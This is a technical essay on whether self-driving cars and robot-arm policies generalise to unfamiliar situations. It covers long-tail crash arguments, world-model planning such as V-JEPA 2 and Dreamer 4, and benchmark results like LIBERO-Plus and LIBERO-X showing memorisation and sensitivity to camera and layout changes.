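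Recent results weaken the argument from compounding errors more than the other two. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so if its errors compounded unchecked, it would rarely get through a working day. Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The quadratic bound describes the worst case for a policy that learns only from an expert's recordings. It is still a good reason to distrust such a policy, but the leading driverless cars no longer learn that way.

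### Why fixing each surprise may not be enough

Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no jackpot winner and might conclude that there is no jackpot. Driving data can miss the most important events in the same way, and Koopman thinks the long tail of rare events contains too many of them to ignore.

An invented example shows how rare surprises limit progress. Suppose a new fleet meets 200 surprises per million miles. Half come from ten common kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 miles, and the rest from 100,000 rare kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. Suppose also that the engineers fix every kind perfectly the first time they see it.

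| Miles driven so far | Surprises per million miles, common kinds | Surprises per million miles, rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | about 0 | 99.9 |
| 10 million | 0 | 99.0 |
| 100 million | 0 | 90.5 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 36.8 |

The rate of surprises halves over the first million miles but falls by less than 1% over the next nine million, even though the engineers fix almost a thousand more kinds of surprise in that time.

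*What's Hard About Long Tails?* adds severity to the argument, using the example of a company that loses money to fires. By fixing the cause of each fire, the company eventually prevents 95% of them, but the rare catastrophic fire is as likely as before, and the smaller fires that served as warnings have stopped. In the example, a catastrophic fire has an infinite cost, so preventing ordinary fires can never make up for it. The harm from road crashes is finite, so a fleet that prevents most ordinary crashes has still done some good even if the rarest dangers remain.

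The table also shows that after ten billion miles, roughly the distance that Tesla's customers have driven, hardly any of those 100,000 kinds would still be new. But if the same 100 surprises per million miles came from ten million kinds, about 90 per million miles would still be of a new kind after ten billion miles. How much a large fleet helps therefore depends on how many kinds there are, which developers would have to estimate from how often new ones still appear.

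The example also assumes that every fix works, which favours the developers. Koopman cites a *Wired* report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. He suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behaviour hard to remove, but says the cause is still unclear.

The other assumption, that every surprise causes a problem, favours the critics. A policy that responded safely to 99 out of 100 unfamiliar kinds would reduce the rare-kind rate from 100 to 1 before anyone fixed anything. People can respond safely to unfamiliar situations, as Koopman shows with an example from his own driving. He saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. He didn't need earlier experience with invisible leashes,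 only a tendency to slow down when a scene looked wrong. Wayve and Tesla say that their policies have learned this kind of caution, while Marcus's account of neural networks implies that it will be patchy. The long-tail argument depends mainly on how reliably policies show this caution, and a handful of incidents chosen by either side can't settle that.

Tesla and other developers search for rare failures and create training material to match. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes this approach. If one batch of synthetic scenes covers a whole family of rare events, progress will be faster than the table shows. Koopman expects such methods to help with unusual combinations but probably not to be enough. Waymo, which has the most driverless experience in the United States, told Axios that more data and smarter models offer no shortcut.

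Koopman thinks that catching enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Until then, he argues, remote assistants must supply the judgement that the cars lack. That works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and *Centaur* (2025) suggests that this is difficult. The best of the uncertainty measures it compared flagged only 62.8% of the cases in which a driving policy failed. Switching to a conservative fallback plan whenever the policy was unsure also cut its progress score from 86.5 to below 15.

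Remote assistants can also be wrong. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, describes a robotaxi in Austin that sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, which was stopped with its red lights on.

### What each side predicted

Brooks has published dated forecasts since 2018 and scores them every January. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He objects that the cars still rely on remote staff and stop in fewer places than human drivers would. Those are fair comments on how much the cars do alone, but Level 4 permits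 remote assistance, and passengers already had much of the service he had not expected before 2032.

Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real taxi service. By June, Tesla had some cars running with nobody inside in three Texas cities. Marcus wrote in August 2023 that no self-driving car had yet proved itself, which no longer holds, at least for Waymo.

Developers' predictions have a worse record. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have passed their dates, and by his count none has come true, even late. In 2019 Brooks also recorded Musk's prediction that Tesla would have a million cars on the road in 2020 that needed no attention from a driver. In October 2025 Musk promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and a month later he reduced this to doubling a fleet that had started at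 30. Marcus quotes a 2016 *New York Times* article that began "Autonomous cars have arrived." Domonoske and Schmitz (2026) reported in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that robotaxis had arrived, but only in some cities.

The executives were wrong to expect cars that would soon work almost anywhere, and the critics underestimated how useful a car could be within a chosen area with people available to help it. Waymo's success is therefore evidence against the critics' predicted timing, but it is weaker evidence on whether a policy can work without human help in a place it was not trained on.

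Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo was in about a dozen in August 2026, according to McDowell (2026).

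## The case that generalisation needs world models or built-in structure

Engineers at Waymo, which runs the most experienced driverless fleet in the United States, do not think end-to-end training is enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems are "not able to meet our safety bar". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to add world models. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds them, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

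LeCun and Waymo agree with Tesla and Wayve that machines have to learn from data, but disagree with them over whether a policy that maps observations straight to actions is enough. LeCun would add a learned model that predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a planner that uses the predictions. Waymo and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, would add maps, extra sensors, explicit rules and independent checks. A car can have both kinds of addition. Prediction should help a machine find the right action in an unfamiliar situation, and checks should limit the harm when it picks the wrong one.

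### How a world model chooses an action

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system that LeCun helped to develop at Meta. The version that controls a robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC, works like this:

1. An encoder network turns the camera image into a list of numbers, z, that describes the scene.
2. A predictor network estimates the description that would follow an action a: z′ = f(z, a). Feeding z′ back in with another action extends the prediction by a step.
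3. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, which the encoder also turns into numbers. The cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final description and the goal's.
4. The planner tries hundreds of random action sequences, keeps the cheapest, samples new ones around them and repeats. This search is the cross-entropy method.
5. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

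A world model learns to predict the results of actions, whereas a policy trained by imitation learns to copy a demonstrator. A world model can therefore learn from failed attempts too, and a photograph can specify a new goal without new demonstrations. Much of the training can also use video with no robot in it. Assran and colleagues trained their model's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained its predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

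World models may generalise better because the consequences of actions vary less between places than the correct actions do. A right turn in Singapore requires different driving from one in Boston, but the car responds to its steering wheel in the same way. The argument is weaker for other people's behaviour, because there is no good reason to expect a model that has only seen Boston drivers to predict Singapore drivers correctly.

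### Predicting pixels or abstract features

Some world models generate the next camera image. To do this well they have to predict every leaf on a tree, which is mostly impossible and rarely useful. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the encoder's description of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. During training, the researchers hide patches of a video and minimise

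| P(E(visible patches)) − Ē(full video) |

at the hidden patches. E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy is there because the task has a useless perfect solution: an encoder that gives every scene the same description makes prediction trivial. Training does not adjust Ē directly, which helps to prevent that.

An abstract description may omit a detail that some task needs. Predicting pixels keeps the details but can bury the important ones. In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a humanoid robot whose network generated plausible video of its arm reaching for the correct object, but then produced the wrong movement. They altered the network's internal features to see which affected the action. In one case the most influential region was a person in the background, which looks like the shortcut learning that critics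 find in ordinary policies. After they trained these features to match those of DINOv2, an image network, success in familiar conditions rose from 34% to 80%, and results with unfamiliar objects and instructions also improved.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy trained by imitation, and with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. They ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the robot data used to train V-JEPA 2-AC.

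| Task | Octo, two labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, two labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

This is good evidence that planning with a world model can work zero-shot on a real robot, especially since V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from about 23,000 recorded movements and Octo from over a million. It is weaker evidence that planning beats imitation in general, because Octo dates from 2024 and stronger policies have appeared since.

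The system also relied on human help. The researchers tried several camera positions to find one that suited the model. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied intermediate photographs, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, so the planner did not have to infer that the object must be grasped first. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, or nearly five minutes for a full run of 18 actions. Cosmos took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidate plans, so the comparison between features and pixels is partly a comparison of speed.

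### Training and testing inside a model

Searching before every action is slow, so developers can instead train a policy in advance by letting it practise inside the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) does this with Dreamer 4 in the video game Minecraft. The researchers trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play, taught it to predict players' actions and rewards, and then improved the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generated. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds after practising in the game itself, whereas Dreamer 4 did not interact with the game before its test. That restriction matters for robots because they can break things while they practise.

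Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 Minecraft test games, each lasting an hour and set in a new random world. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made one in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, whereas experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find one. Its world model receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, so a place can change when the player looks away and then returns.

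Hafner and colleagues then tested generalisation in Minecraft, which has an ordinary landscape and two strange regions, the Nether and the End, with different blocks and colours. They trained the model on video from all three but included the player's key presses only for the ordinary landscape. Its predictions of what each action would do in the other two regions still achieved 76% to 80% of the benefit of having key presses for all three. But when they left out the Nether videos, the model generated Nether scenes poorly. What the model learned about actions carried over only to regions that appeared in the training video. This is useful because video is much easier to collect than demonstrations, but the video still has to cover the places where the machine will work.

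*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reported that robot policies trained inside a world model did 37.5% better on average than the comparison methods in unfamiliar simulated conditions. Building that world model required over 300,000 recorded movements from the same simulator, covering only four tasks.

World models appeal to developers of driving systems because they can generate events too rare to record. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) that match the camera images. Its engineers can use a text prompt to add a tornado or an elephant, rearrange the other road users, or replay a real drive with a different action to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Robot developers test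 their systems in world models in a similar way.

Genie 3 learned from a very wide range of videos, so it may well cover events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. But its simulated elephant may not move like a real one, in which case a policy trained on it may learn the wrong response. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. Its announcement contains striking clips but no measurement of their realism and no evidence that the simulations improved the cars' driving.

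### Where prediction goes wrong

A world model is also learned, so it can fail outside its training distribution for the same reasons a policy can. Planning with it adds two more difficulties.

One is that errors grow with the horizon, the number of steps predicted. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most e, and each step multiplies the error already present by L. After H steps the error can reach

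e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If e is one millimetre and L is 1.1, the error can reach 16 millimetres after ten steps and about 1.2 metres after fifty. Replanning after every action helps because each new image replaces the predicted state with the real one, but it does not help with a decision whose consequences appear only fifty steps later. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the horizon.

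The other difficulty is that planning favours plans that the model rates too well. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true score of 10, where lower is better, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8, only because the model underestimated that plan's score the most. With ten plans, it would be about 8.5. Searching more plans therefore improves the best estimate without improving the chosen plan. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which the search drifts towards action sequences that are not in the training data.

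*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by carrying out the plan after every round of search. In a simulated task of moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the plans' predicted results kept improving. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. The other six failed at most 8%. The models had been built for these tasks, so the failures did not depend on an unfamiliar environment.

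On the door task, the model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on that task. It did not help on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because actions within that range can still form a sequence that the model mispredicts.

Tian and colleagues reduced the fault by training a small network to infer the movement between two successive predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions did not match that movement. On the door task, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time across the models they tested. Part of the fault came from training data in which some recorded positions disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected positions reached 82%.

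*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the world model on the situations that its planner reaches. This is the same idea as DAgger, and it also needs someone or something to supply the correct outcome for each new situation. A simulator can do this easily, but doing it on a road may mean carrying out a bad plan to see what happens.

### A transfer test in Miami and Austin

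If world models learn how traffic works in general, one trained in some cities should predict traffic in others. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, July 2026) tested this with a JEPA model. The model was trained on nuPlan, a collection of drives in Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore (the paper's description of the data adds Las Vegas), and tested on scenes from Miami and Austin. It received the positions, speeds and headings of the car and its 20 nearest road users over 30 time steps, and predicted an abstract description of the next 20 steps.

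Jaiswal scored each scene by its surprise, the mean squared difference between the predicted description and the encoder's description of what really happened:

s = (1/d) ‖z_predicted − z_actual‖²

Here d, the length of each description, is 512. Jaiswal's earlier *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) found high scores at busy junctions and pedestrian crossings, and low scores where a few cars drove in parallel lanes.

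The main comparison used 63,000 training scenes per condition and three seeds, meaning three training runs with different random starting points.

| Training data | Scenes | Runs | Mean surprise in Miami and Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan cities only | 63,000 | 3 | 0.273 |
| Sample of both collections | 63,000 | 3 | 0.228 |
| Miami and Austin only | 200,000 | 1 | 0.264 |
| Both collections in full | 263,000 | 3 | 0.236 |

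The mixed training set lowered surprise by 16.5% without adding any scenes, and Jaiswal concludes that geographic diversity matters more than volume. However, the mixed set was a random sample of a pool with 200,000 scenes from Miami and Austin and 63,000 from elsewhere, so it would have contained roughly 48,000 other scenes from those two cities. Only the model trained on nuPlan alone was zero-shot, and it did worst. The model trained only on Miami and Austin would be better support for diversity, since it had more than three times as much local data as the mixed model but still showed higher surprise. But that was a single run whose training became unstable, and Jaiswal advises caution about it.

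Surprise is also hard to compare across models, because each one learns its own encoder. A model whose encoder leaves out more detail can show less surprise because it has less to predict. The study did not test driving, as no planner used the predictions and the model never saw a camera image. It gives some reason to train on varied cities, in line with Lin and colleagues' robot results, but hardly any evidence that a world model would let a car drive safely in a new city.

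### Maps, sensors and independent checks

To deal with unfamiliar situations, Waymo avoids depending on any one learned component. Its system starts with two networks. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes more slowly. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the slower network can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

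The networks pass learned descriptions to each other, as in an end-to-end system, and training can adjust all the networks together. But they also produce structured outputs that people and other programs can read, such as a list of objects and a graph of the road. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes detailed maps, which the car uses as a kind of memory to compare with what its sensors detect.

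Mobileye takes a similar approach. According to I-Connect007's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite*, it builds maps from data collected by customers' cars, applies mathematical safety rules, and runs two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also argues for a structured middle path, but presents it as a way to handle 99% of everyday driving and leaves the long tail of rare situations to other research.

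The best argument for explicit rules is that some of them hold everywhere. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed and grip, not on what the buildings look like, so a rule about stopping distance needs no retraining for a new city such as Singapore. The rule still needs the right inputs, including how slippery the road is and where the other cars are.

The argument for separate sensors rests on probability. If two perception systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. If just 1% of the pedestrians missed by one system are also missed by the other, both will miss the same one once in a million, a hundred times as often. Heavy rain, or the same gap in both systems' training data, could easily produce that much overlap. The same concern applies to Waymo's validation layer, which is itself partly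 learned and cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from all the information it receives.

Built-in knowledge can also be wrong. For example, a map may show a lane that roadworks have since closed, which can mislead a car that doesn't give its sensors priority.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, make a more theoretical case. A Motley Fool forum thread, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), quotes them as saying that they restrict their system's architecture "for the sake of reducing the generalization error". A network with fewer possible solutions is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training recordings. This reasoning is statistically sound for new examples from the same distribution, but in a different city a restriction helps only if the assumption behind it still holds.

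End-to-end developers reply that this structure limits scale. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy told a conference that Tesla had liked its modular system because it was "so much easier to debug", but found human values too hard to write as code. Third-party notes on *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* add that a single network is simpler to enlarge and that information gets lost between modules. Detailed maps and costly sensors also slow expansion, since someone has to map each city and equip each car. Wayve argues that its single network adapts to new cities more easily.

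Waymo's current design answers part of this objection. Its networks exchange full learned descriptions as well as lists of objects, so less information should be lost, and the company now prefers a few large networks to many small ones because it distrusts "brittle human priors". The cost of maps and sensors remains. Thirumalai gave Axios no figures from Waymo's trials of pure end-to-end driving, and Axios points out that the safety standards he recommends also favour a company with Waymo's head start. Mobileye accepts in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* that end-to-end systems can be highly adaptable, but objects that they are hard to interpret, validate or modify. This becomes a practical problem when a new country has different traffic laws and a regulator wants to know that the car will obey them.

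## Robot arms tested with changed scenes, objects and instructions

Robot arms are useful for testing whether a policy has learned a task or memorised its training scenes, because researchers can change one thing in a simulated scene and repeat the attempt thousands of times. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a 2023 simulated benchmark of one arm doing tabletop jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. Developers usually report the average success rate on 40 of its tasks, divided into four suites of ten. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the Spatial suite varies object positions, the Object suite varies the objects themselves, and the Goal suite varies the task while keeping the scene fixed. The Long suite combines these variations in jobs with several stages.

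Developers typically fine-tune a pretrained vision-language-action model on LIBERO's demonstrations, then test it on the same 40 tasks. By 2025, several models succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### Why a score above 95% proved so little

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, background and goal are identical, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. So a policy can score well by replaying a memorised movement.

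Another reason for doubt is that LIBERO barely measures whatever robot pretraining contributes. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* includes a version of the Qwen team's model with no large-scale robot pretraining. It scored 98.2% on LIBERO, slightly more than the 97.6% of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had plenty of such pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues tested directly for memorisation with the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they put alphabet soup where the dressing normally stood, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put the dressing back and replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made almost the same movement as before and picked up the dressing.

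Those are single demonstrations, but the researchers also measured success rates for three models over 50 attempts per task. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time when an object was more than about 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 tolerated roughly twice that distance before its success rate also fell to zero. The models could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but they failed when one instruction combined the two.

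The paper's main result, a drop in the models' scores from over 90% to 0%, comes from tests with moved objects and altered tasks. Scores changed much less when the researchers recoloured objects or reworded instructions, although some of this robustness was misleading.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran the most thorough version of this test. They changed seven aspects of LIBERO's scenes separately and tested ten models, none of which had trained on the changes. Averaging their results for the ten models gives these drops from the original success rates:

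| Change | What the researchers altered | Average drop, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the fixed camera | 62 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 30 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | Longer, indirect or more complicated wording | 25 |
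| Background | Textures of the room and table | 23 |

π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts in the original scenes, but in only 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a different starting pose. Fei and colleagues call such changes modest. That is fair for some of them, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but others doubled its distance or moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene. A person controlling the arm would still manage, though the picture would look very different.

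Results also varied widely between models. New backgrounds lowered success rates by less than five percentage points for the best models and by 65 for the worst. Much of the difference comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. After the fixed camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. With the fixed camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, but with both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Some of the apparent tolerance of changed lighting and viewpoints therefore comes from the wrist camera's close-up view, which changed much less.

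In the layout tests, adding unfamiliar objects to the table had little effect on five of the models, which suggests that they had learned which object mattered. Moving the target reduced performance far more, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned where the target usually stands.

A real kitchen differs from the training scenes in many ways at once, so they also tested changes in pairs. Let s₀ be the success rate in the original scene, and s₁ and s₂ the rates under each change alone. If the two changes did their damage independently, success under both would be

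s₁₂ = s₁s₂ / s₀

If a policy succeeds 97% of the time under the original conditions, and 80% and 70% of the time under two separate changes, it should succeed 58% of the time under both changes together if their effects are independent. In tests of 2,000 attempts each, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independence would predict. Tests of one change at a time are therefore likely to overestimate how well a policy will do in a new room.

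Fei and colleagues then assembled 10,030 altered tasks into a public benchmark, also called LIBERO-Plus, which other researchers now use to compare models.

### When ignoring the instruction looks like robustness

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest drop in performance, but this doesn't by itself show that the models understand language well. A policy that has learned to choose its actions from the image alone would show no drop at all, because new wording can't change what it does.

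To find out which explanation was right, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and dropped sharply only on the Long suite. They then kept the scene but changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object.

LIBERO makes this shortcut easy to learn because most of its scenes appear with very few tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0.5 still succeeded in 46.9% of attempts. It did best on the Long suite, at 72.8%, and worst on the Goal suite, at 10.8%. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy without a usable instruction should pick the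 right task about 10% of the time, which is close to the measured rate.

π0.5 does use language. With proper instructions it averages 97.6% across the four suites, so it must succeed on at least 90% of the Goal tasks, where it needs the instructions. It seems to use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't make the task clear, and to rely on the scene otherwise.

The Qwen team's RoboTwin-IF is a fairer test of language because every scene allows several possible tasks. In one scene, a bell, a stapler and some loose objects are all within reach, and only the instruction shows whether to ring the bell, press the stapler or lift an object. When the instructions used wording absent from training, π0.5 succeeded in 49.6% of attempts and Qwen-RobotManip in 72.2%. Both models clearly use the instruction but still often fail.

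### Harder versions of the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, apply changes cumulatively. They trained five models on 2,520 new demonstrations, with an average of six tasks per scene instead of LIBERO's 2.6, and tested them at five levels. π0.5 did best at every level:

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object position | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% |
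| 3 | Objects swap places, and irrelevant ones appear | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and kinds of object | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% |

Only part of these low scores reflects a failure to generalise. Level 1 is close to the training scenes, yet π0.5 failed a third of the time, partly because each attempt had to finish within 1.1 times the average human time. The generalisation gap is the further 47 points lost between levels 1 and 5. Objects of a kind absent from training were especially difficult. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded with them in 7.2% of attempts, compared with 28.9% when the difficulty was a similar-looking object nearby.

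*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* tests models on LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that separates new arrangements from new tasks. π0.5 was again the best model, succeeding in 64.0% of attempts with new spatial combinations but only 21.2% with new task combinations.

LIBERO-X also shows the limits of training on altered scenes. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 demonstrations with changes like those in their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. Training on them raised one model's score on that benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. But a model trained on that data succeeded in 0.9% of attempts when Wang and colleagues tested it at level 1 of LIBERO-X. The same kind of model trained on the much smaller LIBERO-X set succeeded in 29.0%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the larger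 set re-renders LIBERO's old movements in new surroundings, so the movements vary little. That is plausible, but the model trained on the LIBERO-X set was also trained on scenes much closer to the test.

### What newer policies can handle

The benchmark results from 2025 are already a poor guide to the best models. The Qwen team's report gives these LIBERO-Plus success rates, for models trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then tested on the altered scenes:

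| Change | π0 | π0.5 | Qwen model without robot pretraining | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8% | 78.4% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Starting pose | 6.0% | 73.6% | 44.9% | 75.5% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 97.7% |
| Layout | 68.9% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Instruction | 58.8% | 80.8% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
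| Overall | 53.6% | 84.4% | 78.3% | 89.0% |

Another version of Qwen-RobotManip, which also receives a record of what the robot has just seen and done, reached 91.4%. The Qwen team ran this comparison with a competitor's model, π0.5, but its figure for that model looks fair, since *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6%. With about 10,000 altered tasks, chance should change an overall score by less than a percentage point. However, all these tasks are variants of the same 40 in one simulator.

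The two Qwen columns compare the model with and without robot pretraining. Without it, the model already handled new lighting, backgrounds and wording, presumably because its backbone had learned from varied images and text. Robot pretraining added 17 points when the camera moved and 31 when the arm started in a different pose. Both changes affect how the arm should move relative to what the camera shows, which a model can't learn from web images. This supports the developers' argument that varied data produces general skills, as long as the data varies in the relevant respect.

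A different training method can also help, but often with only some kinds of change. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a policy much less sensitive to visual changes. The policy still scored only 50.8% overall, mainly because it did badly with reworded instructions and new starting poses.

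The Qwen team's other simulated tests differed more from the training conditions, and success rates were much lower. On multi-stage household jobs that were absent from training, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 14.9% of the time, nearly three times the next-best model's rate. The team also trained it on one type of robot arm and tested it on three others. It succeeded in 42.9% of attempts on the arm most like the original, but in only 5.9% on the least similar.

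### Tests on physical robots

In simulation, researchers can specify exactly what changes between tests, but simulations leave out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as friction and soft materials. Physical tests include these difficulties but usually involve far fewer attempts.

Physical Intelligence's 2025 paper on π0.5 gives the best-known evidence of success in new places. The company tested wheeled, two-armed robots on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in the training data. The policy had learned from about 400 hours of household work by such robots in around 100 other homes, along with web data and recordings from other robots. In new test rooms, it performed better as the number of training homes grew. With about 100 training homes, it roughly matched a policy trained in the test rooms themselves on the same tasks. This is strong evidence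 that such policies can do more than replay memorised scenes. But three homes are too few to show how often the robot would fail in homes generally, and the household jobs resembled those in the training data.

The Qwen team tested its model on a real two-armed robot, with cluttered backgrounds, unfamiliar objects and, in one task, a flashing disco light. The model succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 15. The 95% confidence interval for the Qwen model's success rate is about 74% to 95%, so it clearly outperformed π0.5, but its exact success rate is uncertain. The 40 attempts covered only four tasks on one type of robot, and followed nearly 23 hours of demonstrations on that robot.

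Small tests can also make a policy that is better overall look like one that generalises better. Lin and colleagues also tried the training method from *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, which delays the use of images, on three real tasks, such as moving an egg from a pan to a bowl. In 90 attempts with new lighting, a changed camera set-up or extra objects, success rose from 44% to 60%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 1 to 30 percentage points. Success in familiar conditions also rose, from 75% to 88%. The gap between familiar and changed conditions was therefore 30 points with the old method and 28 with the new one. The new method produced a better policy, but these trials don't show that it became noticeably less sensitive to change. In simulation, the same model's gap narrowed from 30 points to 22.

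Of these physical tests, the one in *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the tightest error bars. The RoboGene system uses a language model to propose tasks for people to demonstrate to robots, favouring the objects and skills it has used least. Human designers tend to choose simple tasks, and basic skills such as picking and placing made up more than 40% of the human-designed set. The researchers pretrained π0 on demonstrations of each set of tasks, then gave each resulting policy 50 demonstrations of each of five new two-armed tasks. They then tested the policies with new objects, backgrounds, lighting, instructions or clutter. Each policy made 1,500 attempts, 60 for every combination of task and change.

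| Source of the pretraining tasks | Success with changed conditions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGene | 40.2% | 37.7–42.7% |
| Human designers | 19.0% | 17.1–21.1% |

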